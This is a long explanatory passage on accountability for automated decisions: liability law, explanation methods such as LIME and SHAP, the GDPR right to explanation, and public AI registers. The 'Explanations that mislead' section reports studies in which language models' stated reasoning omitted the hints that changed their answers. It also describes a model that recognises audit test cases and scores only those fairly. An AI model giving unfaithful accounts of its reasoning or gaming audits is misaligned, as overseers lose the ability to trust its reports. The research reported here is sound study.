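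Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence against bias than it sounds, because most applications would fail even without a biased tool. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures of 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and 27 million job offers, or one offer for every 13 applications. Testing for age bias requires comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants when the feature is on, using the applicants' ages and the software's scores.

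Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. The case could fail because the tools are fair or because the plaintiffs could not get the data. Either way, employers remain answerable for the tools they use, because agency liability adds the vendor as a defendant without releasing the employer.

### How the AI Act divides the work

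The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. For "high-risk" systems, it gives separate duties to the developer, which it calls the "provider", and the deployer. These systems include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, and software that screens job applicants.

The vendor of the benefits model would have to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and build the system to record events and allow human oversight. It would also have to assess whether the product meets the requirements before selling it, and correct faults that appear later. The city office would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It would also have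 to tell claimants that it uses the system and, as a public body, assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first use.

This division roughly follows what each party knows. The vendor knows the model, and the office knows the claimants and the caseworkers' schedule. But an office that substantially modifies the model, or sells it to other cities under its own name, takes on the developer's duties. The Act also requires the vendor and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs. In the earlier example, such an agreement could have required the cloud company to announce the update that led to the extra flags.

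The division works less well for choices that fall between the two roles. If the vendor ships the model with a threshold of 70 and the manager leaves it there, each can say the other was responsible for the threshold. The Act requires human oversight from both, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate of false flags.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as the benefits model. The Act's main sanctions are fines and orders from public authorities. It gives people no separate right to compensation, so a claimant who has lost money must rely on another law.

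### Software as a defective product

Manufacturers may have to answer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers in the EU have long been liable for defective products even when they were not at fault, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The revised directive covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, even if the program was sound when the customer received it. It cannot use a licence term to exclude this liability towards the injured person.

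The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Two new rules make this easier:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer may then try to prove the opposite.

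Rules like these would have helped the plaintiffs in the Workday case, who could not see the tests. But the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data, not purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient harmed by diagnostic software can use it, but a driver who lost income or a claimant whose benefit stopped usually cannot.

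The Commission had planned a second law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022. The directive would have kept the requirement of fault but let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Outside data protection law, people with financial losses must therefore mostly rely on national fault rules, which often require them to prove what happened inside someone else's software.

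### Fault or strict liability

Under fault liability, a defendant pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability because victims don't have to find out who was at fault. Critics object that strict liability penalises careful companies and may keep useful software off the market.

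Suppose the benefits office's model leads to 100 wrongly stopped payments a year. Each costs the claimant 900 dollars in further losses, such as late rent charges, on top of the benefit that the office must repay anyway. A second check would cost the office 30,000 dollars a year and prevent 60 of these errors, saving claimants 54,000 dollars. A court would therefore probably consider the check part of reasonable care.

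| Dollars a year | Without the second check | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' further losses | 90,000 | 36,000 |
| Office's total cost under fault liability | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Office's total cost under strict liability | 90,000 | 66,000 |

Both rules give the office a reason to introduce the check, but the claimants bear the losses from the remaining 40 errors under fault liability, while the office bears them under strict liability. This affects whether the office should use the model at all. If the model saves 50,000 dollars a year in staff time, a careful office gains 20,000 dollars under fault liability and will keep it. Counting the claimants' losses, however, the city and its residents are 16,000 dollars worse off than without the model. Under strict liability the office would bear that loss itself, so it would have a reason to stop using the model.

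The calculation assumes that every claimant sues and wins. If only half do, strict liability costs the office 45,000 dollars without the check and 48,000 with it, so the office saves money by skipping the check. Fault liability has the same problem, often more severely, because each claimant must also prove that the office neglected a reasonable precaution. People with small losses rarely sue, and *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that experts think lawsuits over hiring software are few partly because applicants don't know that employers use it. Collective actions, disclosure and presumptions may therefore affect a company's incentives more than the choice between fault and strict liability.

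In practice, strict liability also overlaps with liability for fault. A claimant under the Product Liability Directive need not prove carelessness but must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Every statistical model makes errors, so a court cannot treat each error as a defect. It will have to ask how many errors are acceptable and whether a better design was available, much as it would when deciding fault. The manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has ruled this defence out. For a model that keeps learning after the sale, this defence brings back the question of foresight on which Matthias based his argument for a responsibility gap.

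Fault liability makes the manager and the vendor justify themselves in public, an advantage the figures don't measure. To decide whether the office was careless, a court has to ask why the manager chose the threshold and what the vendor had told him. Under strict liability, an insurer can pay without either of them having to justify their decisions, though a claimant behind on rent may prefer quick payment to an explanation.

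## Explanations as a way of giving an account

A claimant who asks the benefits office for an explanation may want to know how the model works, why it flagged her claim, or why the office uses such a model at all. The office can fully answer any one of these questions without answering the other two.

### Three things to explain

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguish a system's "functionality" from the reasons for a specific decision. Functionality is the system's general logic, such as the kinds of data it uses, its criteria and its likely effects. The reasons for a specific decision are the facts and weights behind one person's result. An organisation can explain functionality at any time, but it can usually explain a specific decision only afterwards. If the model is simple and the organisation has published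 it, people can work out their own result in advance.

Neither explanation shows that the decision was acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts a distinction from earlier research between explanation and justification. An explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons for accepting it. The manager could correctly explain that the model adds points for moving house and still owe the council a reason why people who move should face more checks.

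*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends separate explanations for developers, operators, supervisory bodies and affected people. In the benefits office, the needs might divide like this:

| What the office explains | Example | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | It adds points for late forms and for a recent move, and flags scores of 70 or more | Regulators and auditors, who look for errors across many claims |
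| Why it flagged this claim | Three late forms and a move gave a score of 75 | The claimant, and the caseworker who must confirm or reject the flag |
| Why its use is justified | Evidence that lateness and moves predict errors, and reasons for accepting the wrong flags | The council, which decides whether the office should use the model |

A court reviewing a stopped payment may need all three. The claimant's explanation also has to be specific. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) grades the explanations people received in real disputes. It counts a phrase such as "failed to meet requirements" as only a partial explanation. In borderline cases, it looks at whether the explanation let the person identify something specific to contest.

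### A model simple enough to check

Suppose the vendor's model uses only two facts about a claimant:

score = 30 + 10 × late forms + 15 if the claimant moved house

A claimant with three late forms and a move scores 30 + 30 + 15 = 75, so the model flags her claim. Anyone can explain this formula without a special technique, so it is a good test of the techniques engineers use on models they cannot read, such as neural networks. Even a small neural network can have hundreds of adjustable numbers, and large ones have many millions.

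### Local approximation

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", describes a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. It takes four steps:

1. Create many altered versions of the case.
2. Run the model on each version.
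3. Give more weight to the versions that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the results.

If *f* is the model and *g* is the simple formula, LIME chooses the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* is an altered case, and the squared term measures how far the simple formula's output for it is from the model's. The weight π(*z*) shrinks as *z* becomes less like the original. The penalty Ω(*g*) keeps the formula short, for instance by ruling out any formula with more than ten features.

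If LIME varies the two facts in the benefits model directly, it recovers the model's own rule of 10 points for each late form and 15 for a move. On a real model, it produces only an approximation that holds for cases similar to this claimant's. If the model's output is sharply nonlinear even among those cases, there may be no short formula that fits, though LIME can measure how poor the fit is.

LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It got 94 percent of unseen posts right, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have trusted it. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

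Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to chance differences in the altered cases. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) contradicts this, listing the random sampling of those cases among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Some variation between runs matters little to a developer looking for faults, but it matters more to a claimant who is given the result of one run as the official reason for losing her income.

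### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which divides a score among the features using Shapley values, the same method that can divide a compensation bill among contributors. SHAP starts from the average score and calculates how much each fact about the claimant moves the score away from it.

The average claimant has 0.5 late forms, and one in five claimants has moved, so the average score is 30 + 5 + 3 = 38. SHAP has to account for the 37 points between 38 and 75. For each feature *i*, it computes

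φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of features, *S* runs through every set of the other features, and *f*(*S*) is the expected score when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction with factorials averages over all the orders in which someone could learn the features.

The benefits model has two features and therefore two orders. Learning about the late forms first raises the expected score from 38 to 63, and learning about the move then raises it to 75. In the other order, the move raises it from 38 to 50 and the late forms raise it to 75. Lateness adds 25 points and moving adds 12 in both orders. For a formula that simply adds up its features, there is a shortcut, the feature's weight times its distance from the average:

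- **Lateness:** 10 × (3 − 0.5) = 25
- **Moving:** 15 × (1 − 0.2) = 12

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once: the contributions add up to the actual score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. But the proof doesn't settle what to assume about features that are correlated. The figures above treat lateness and moving as unrelated. Suppose instead that people who moved average 1.5 late forms, perhaps because their post went astray, and that 60 percent of claimants with three late forms have moved. Learning that someone moved then also suggests late forms, and the contributions become 23 for lateness and 14 for moving, even though the model, the claimant and the score are unchanged.

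Exact calculation also becomes slow because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Ten features give 1,024 sets and twenty give more than a million, so in practice engineers estimate the values.

### Counterfactual explanations

A claimant may care less about points than about what would have prevented the flag. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change in their data that would have led to a different result. The claimant's letter could say that her score would have been 65 with two late forms, below the threshold of 70, or 60 without the move.

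For a complicated model, a computer searches for an altered case *x′* that minimises

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term pulls the score towards the desired result *y′*, and the second keeps the altered case close to the real one, *x*. The computer raises λ until the score is near enough to *y′*. Wachter and her co-authors suggest measuring distance by

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

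where MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, is the typical spread of feature *k*. This measure usually changes only a few features, so the result fits in a sentence. It needs adjusting for yes-or-no facts. Most claimants have not moved, so the typical spread of that feature is zero and the formula divides by zero. The office would have to pick another scale, and its choice would determine whether "one fewer late form" or "no move" counts as the nearest alternative.

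"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" tests the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. With an ordinary distance measure, the search proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student. The scaled measure produced usable statements. One was that a Black student's predicted score would have been average if the student had scored higher on the entrance exam and been "white", which showed that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students never changed their race, although the same network had scored them. So a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part in the prediction.

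Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, doubt the second aim. Suppose an explanation showed that a fourth late form would have *lowered* the claimant's score. That would be odd enough to suggest that the model misjudges somebody with a similar record, but it would not show that the model misjudged her. They name three kinds of evidence that should make an office reverse a decision by its own standards:

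- Other models with equally good support reach a different result for this person.
- The office used wrong facts, for example by recording a form as late when it arrived on time.
- Further facts overrule the prediction, such as payslips proving that the claimant stated her income correctly.

A counterfactual does help with the second kind, because it shows the claimant which fact to check. If one of her three forms was on time, her correct score is 65.

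### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

Even before the GDPR took effect in 2018, scholars disagreed about whether European law entitles her to any of this. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) wrote that the regulation would effectively create a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision.

Wachter and colleagues replied in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. It mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of the non-binding introductory text. An earlier draft had contained the right, and legislators seemed to have removed it on purpose. The binding articles, 13 to 15, require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues read this as covering how a system works, not the reasons for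 one person's result, and called it a "right to be informed".

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought this reading put too much weight on the missing phrase. They argued that information about a decision's logic has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so it must at least enable her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They considered this a right to explanation even without the phrase.

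Edwards and Veale had argued earlier that explanation was probably not the remedy people were looking for, and in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) they turned the discussion towards a "right to better decisions". Their worry about explanation applies to the benefits office, where even a perfect explanation of the 15 points for moving would not remove them.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment, and the firm invoked trade secrecy. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019.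 The firm told CK nothing more, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

The information the firm had given CK also appeared to be wrong. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, but the operator had evidently received an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. An expert for the Vienna court concluded that, to check the firm's account, CK needed the formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

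On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from this duty. Sending her a formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that a national judge could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

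The ruling thus supports Selbst and Powles on the law and comes close to endorsing the counterfactuals that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the duty as excluding the algorithm itself. That goes slightly further than the judgment, which says that disclosing the formula is not enough but does not forbid it.

The court ruled that a firm that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The same procedure applies when an explanation would expose other people's data, a risk that *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews.

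In the benefits office, the claimant would learn that late forms and her move had raised her score, and that one fewer late form would have prevented the flag. The vendor could ask a judge to keep the exact weights from her. The right to an explanation is certain only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so her claim depends largely on whether the caseworker's review was more than a formality. Exercising the right also takes time and money. The Court of Justice of the European Union does not decide the dispute itself (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025), so CK had to go back to the court in Vienna more than five years after her first victory.

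The right also does not include a justification for using late forms at all. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which argues for justification in credit scoring, warns that legal and technical limits can reduce an explanation to only what both allow.

### Methods that disagree

The ruling requires an explanation of what the firm actually applied. For a model that nobody can read, the firm has to rely on techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which can rank the same factors differently even for the two-line benefits model. LIME ranks the move first, with 15 points against 10 for a late form. SHAP ranks lateness first, with 25 points against 12 for the move. Both are correct, because LIME measures the effect of one more late form, while SHAP measures the effect of this claimant's whole record compared with the average.

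Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often this happens. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most compared the top features, their order, and whether each pushed the score up or down. The researchers used these comparisons to define measures of agreement. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top *k* features that two methods have in common, so two lists of five that share three features score 0.6.

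They then compared six methods on four sets of data:

- On the criminal justice data behind the COMPAS debate, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.
- On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both worked with patches of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, which measured the effect of tiny changes to each pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

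Explanation methods tended to disagree more as the number of features and the complexity of the model grew, which is when people most need help. In 86 percent of responses to an online study by the same team, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the benefits model shows. But a score has no single "main reason" until someone specifies the comparison. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare engineers some confusion, but two methods can agree and both misdescribe the model.

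### Explanations that mislead

An organisation defending a decision may prefer the least awkward explanation method, unlike an engineer looking for faults, who has every reason to choose the most revealing one. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that an organisation can use its choice of methods and settings to produce explanations that nobody can contest, because there is no "ground truth" explanation to compare them with.

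The benefits office could do this without giving any false figures. Suppose it compares the claimant only with other people who moved, and that group's lateness is average. The starting score becomes 50, lateness still adds 25 points, and moving adds nothing. The letter could then truthfully leave out moving, the feature that the council might find hardest to defend. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the comparison group in advance.

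Explanations can also be used to deceive. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations, and a study of whether misleading explanations can persuade experts to approve racially biased models. LIME is vulnerable because it tests the model on artificial cases. A dishonest vendor could build a model that recognises these cases and scores them fairly, but scores real claimants by another rule. An auditor who tests the model on real claims has a better chance of noticing this.

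Language models raise a related problem, because the fluent reasons they write for their answers may leave out what influenced those answers. Researchers test for this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then often chose the first option on new questions, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

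Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The tests also detect omissions, and an incomplete explanation can still be partly true. But the results show why an office shouldn't accept a convincing explanation as evidence of what caused a decision. If it used a language model to draft letters to claimants, it would need to check each stated reason against the recorded data and score.

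### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand from the start, instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that any simpler explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the model for 90 percent of claimants is false for the other 10 percent. She also criticised saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's output, because they don't show what the model did with those parts.

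Rudin argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for structured data such as ages, incomes and dates. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and past offences and predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Her argument is strong in the case of the benefits office, whose data are of the same kind. If a two-line formula finds wrong claims as well as a neural network does, the office has no good reason to buy the network and then pay for explanations of it.

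Three replies limit her argument without defeating it. One is that complex models, such as deep neural networks, are often more accurate than simpler ones, as Krishna and his co-authors note. A city that wants software to read scanned letters might find no readable model good enough. It could still use that software only to extract dates and amounts, which a clerk can check, and score the claim with a readable formula.

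A model can also be simple in form but hard to understand. Ribeiro and his co-authors point out that nobody can follow a linear formula with hundreds of significant features. Krishna and his co-authors cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. That result is a reason not to assume that a caseworker will catch errors just because she can see the formula, but it does not weaken the case for letting auditors and claimants' lawyers see it.

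The last is that people can misjudge what they read. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell cite a study in which models built mainly from features that people considered fair were slightly more racially biased, and less accurate. A council that approved the benefits formula because late forms sound like a fair criterion could make the same mistake, so it would also have to look at error rates for different groups.

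### Whom people blame after an explanation

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) also favour readable models, but their argument is that explanations added after the fact can draw blame away from the people who made the system.

People may put some of the blame on software that explains its decisions. They judge one another partly by their reasons for acting, so software that appears to give reasons may look like an agent that intended the result. An explanation can also make the software seem more capable, and people tend to blame those who could have prevented a harm.

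The rest may go to the person affected. An explanation such as "With one fewer late form, you would have kept your payment" makes it sound as if the claimant had been in control, even though she didn't know that late forms counted and had no say in the threshold. Lima and his colleagues call this control illusory, citing a rejected borrower who learns that she has too little collateral but can do nothing about it. They add that companies could deliberately exploit the effect. In US employment law, victims of intentional discrimination already bear the burden of proof, and a company that gives them an explanation can seem to have given them all they need to meet it.

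The evidence for the first effect is indirect. The studies they cite found that people blame AI systems for harm, and in one case blamed software that made bail decisions about as much as human judges. But people did so whether or not the software gave an explanation, so the results don't show that an explanation adds to the blame. Other studies found that people trust explained systems too readily, but that finding is about trust, not blame. Another finding is that people blame an agent *less* if it had good reasons, so an explanation that sounds reasonable might reduce the blame on the machine rather than add to it.

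The claim about affected people has even less support. The cited research shows that people misuse and misunderstand explanations, and that explanations can deceive them. It does not measure whether observers hold a claimant responsible after reading a counterfactual. Researchers could test this by describing the same wrongly stopped payment to three groups, giving one no explanation, another the counterfactual, and the third an account of who chose the features and the threshold. Each group would then divide the blame among the claimant, the model, the vendor and the office.

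Lima and colleagues recommend testing explanations on the people who will receive them, and avoiding language that presents the algorithm as the one acting. Changing the language may have only a small effect on blame, but it would take the office little effort. "The system identified your claim as high-risk" leaves out everyone who made a choice. The letter could instead say that the vendor decided to count late forms, the manager set the threshold at 70, and a named caseworker stopped the payment.

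## Records, disclosure and privacy

The office can name the people behind a stopped payment only if somebody recorded who chose the threshold, when and why. Organisations often keep no such record, even when they aren't trying to hide anything. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call this "unwitting opacity": the people who commission and run a system don't think to record what they did, perhaps because they don't realise anyone will need to know.

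### What to record at each stage

Their remedy is "reviewability", which means designing the whole decision process so that someone else can examine it later. They take the idea from English administrative law. A judge reviewing an official's decision mostly examines how the official reached it, rather than whether the outcome was right. The judge checks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on correct facts, and made the decision herself. Judges can do this without knowing everything the official was thinking. Similarly, a court could find, without understanding how the benefits model calculates a score, that the model used an irrelevant fact about claimants.

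Cobbe, Lee and Singh divide the process into four stages, each with its own records. In the benefits office they might look like this:

| Stage | Records | What a forum could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, the impact assessment, the contract | Why the office wanted to score claims at all, and whether it kept a right to question the vendor |
| Model building | Where the old claims came from, which features the engineers tried or rejected, test results | Whether anyone checked the old caseworkers' labels, and who decided that late forms should count |
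| Decision-making | The claimant's data, the score, the model version, the threshold, what the caseworker saw and did | Whether a form recorded as late had arrived on time, and whether the caseworker opened the file |
| Investigation | Audits, their findings, corrections, what the office disclosed and to whom | When the office first learned of wrong flags, and what it did about them |

Records of individual decisions have to show what people did, because a manual only describes what they are supposed to do. An office's manual may allow ten minutes to review each flagged claim, while its log shows that a caseworker confirmed most flags within forty seconds. A court could use that log to decide whether the caseworker's review was more than a formality, and many of the claimant's rights under the GDPR depend on that.

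Recording and releasing everything would make the relevant information hard to find. Some organisations overwhelm a forum with documents on purpose, and others do so because they haven't considered what it needs. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want records to be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. A claimant might need one page about her own claim, while an auditor might need test results covering thousands of claims.

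The paper does not test the framework in a real organisation. The framework also leaves the choice of records largely to the people whose conduct those records might expose. For example, a manager who expects criticism of a decision threshold has a reason to decide that the minutes of the meeting where it was set are irrelevant.

### Impact assessments and public registers

The GDPR requires an impact assessment when an organisation evaluates people extensively by automated means and makes significant decisions on that basis. A benefits office that evaluates claimants this way, for example, would have to describe what it plans to do with their data, assess the risks to them and explain how it will reduce those risks. A useful record of the assessment also includes who carried it out and what the office changed as a result.

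Canada's federal government introduced its own version in 2019. A department that wants to automate decisions fills in a questionnaire with weighted answers. The total score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards it needs. A system at the second level, for example, needs a peer review, basic tests for bias and a way for a person to override it.

A public register lists the systems that a government uses or is developing. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one. People can use a register to find out that a system exists, whereas an assessment examines how the system might affect them. Two 2026 studies led by Dipto Das at the University of Toronto examined how these instruments work in Canada.

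### What Canada's register contains

The Canadian government published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries. They counted the answers in the standard fields, then read the descriptions to see what they included or omitted about the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the judgement left to staff.

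- Only 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies appear in the register.
- Departments are still developing 44 percent of the systems and have put 39 percent into use.
- Some 86.3 percent of the systems are meant for government employees.
- About 21.4 percent use personal information, and another 24.4 percent of the entries don't specify their data practices.
- Departments built 43.3 percent themselves and got 38.1 percent from vendors. Microsoft alone supplied 46 systems.

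Systems counted in the 86.3 percent can still affect the public significantly. The benefits model would fall into the same category, because caseworkers use it and claimants never see it. One system in the register, the border agency's Fuzzy Search, uses 28 banks of personal data to flag travellers and goods, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the flags. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output, and many don't mention that the output could be wrong.

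The register also seems only loosely connected to the impact assessments. Few entries mention a completed assessment, and the researchers cite a separate count in which only 4 percent of 303 automated government tools had a publicly available one.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". Their evidence supports this for a member of the public who has only the register. It doesn't show that officers lack training or that departments keep no better records internally, because the researchers studied only the register's entries. One researcher did the initial coding, and the group settled doubtful cases by discussion without measuring how often its members agreed, so another team might have sorted some descriptions differently.

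Some systems may be missing from the register because of how a department classifies them. Canadian immigration officers have used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to process visa applications from condensed summaries. The register does not list it under that name. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool and not AI, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a study of another of the department's systems.

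### What visa applicants could learn

That system sorts applications for visitor visas by complexity. It can automatically find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse an applicant, and they make the final decision on every application. They don't see the rules that the system used. The researchers compared the official account of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

The official account consists mainly of the impact assessment, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department reduces it. Only nine of the 65 ask for a long answer. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It described audit trails, records of overrides and tests for bias, but repeatedly noted that many of these documents were not public. A peer review by the National Research Council praised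 the model, a decision tree, for its transparency. It also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

To find out what applicants made of the process, the team collected 3,227 posts from five forums about Canadian immigration. Software sorted them into 42 topics. Only three topics, with about 5 percent of the posts, clearly concerned visitor visas, so the close reading rests on roughly 160 posts. They revealed three gaps between the official account and applicants' experience:

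- **Criteria:** applicants did not know what officers considered sufficient, so they compared bank balances and refusal letters. One person's friend needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. An officer refused it partly because of his finances, although he had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay.
- **Nationality:** the department described one procedure for everyone, but applicants suspected that their passport or the place where they applied made a difference. The assessment covered tests for gender bias and said little about nationality.
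- **Waiting:** the department regarded the effects as moderate and reversible. Applicants wrote about job offers that would expire and about a mother who needed her parents with her before a birth. One said the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390.

None of this shows that the triage system caused a refusal or a delay, since officers make the refusals and many other things slow down a visa. Reddit users may also differ from other applicants, and the researchers could not retrieve deleted posts. But the study shows that the department's documents did not answer applicants' most practical questions. Applicants had to guess at the criteria used to sort them, although reviewers could read the decision tree.

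### Seeing a system and governing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford had already argued, in *Seeing without knowing*, that people who can see a system do not necessarily know how it works or have the means to govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency. Information changes little if its recipients have no power to act on it. Disclosure can harm the people the records describe. Systems also change, so a model the office publishes in January may no longer be the one it uses in June. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking "across" a system, at the people, institutions and software together, instead of only inside the code. Cobbe and colleagues build on this advice by asking for records of the purchase, the model and the caseworker's actions.

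Source code can be uninformative even to experts. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, point out that the source code of a learning system contains the method of learning but not the rule the system learned from its data. Publishing the code also doesn't guarantee that anybody will examine it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of technologies that use logs to make organisations more transparent, notes that open-source software is not automatically more secure, because someone still needs the time and resources to find and fix the errors. It cites the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's view that there is little evidence that transparency is effective for accountability.

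The usual reply is that accountability requires disclosure, even if disclosure is never enough by itself. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites research that treats disclosure as necessary for governing AI and for letting applicants bring discrimination claims. The Workday plaintiffs, for example, may be unable to prove their case without the bias tests and the applicants' data. The survey of logs also mentions that in countries with corrupt auditors, citizens can use published information to bypass them.

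The reply does not contradict Ananny and Crawford, who object to treating visibility as sufficient. Both sides can agree that someone needs the information. Deciding who should get it is harder. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, state their answer in the subtitle: "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes proposals, including one from Rotterdam's Court of Auditors, to write registers for oversight bodies and watchdogs instead of citizens in general, because such bodies can use detailed information.

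For the benefits office, this would mean sending test results to an auditor and giving the claimant the facts about her own claim. The public would still need a basic register, because claimants won't ask the auditor to examine a model that no one outside the office knows exists.

### Conflicts with privacy

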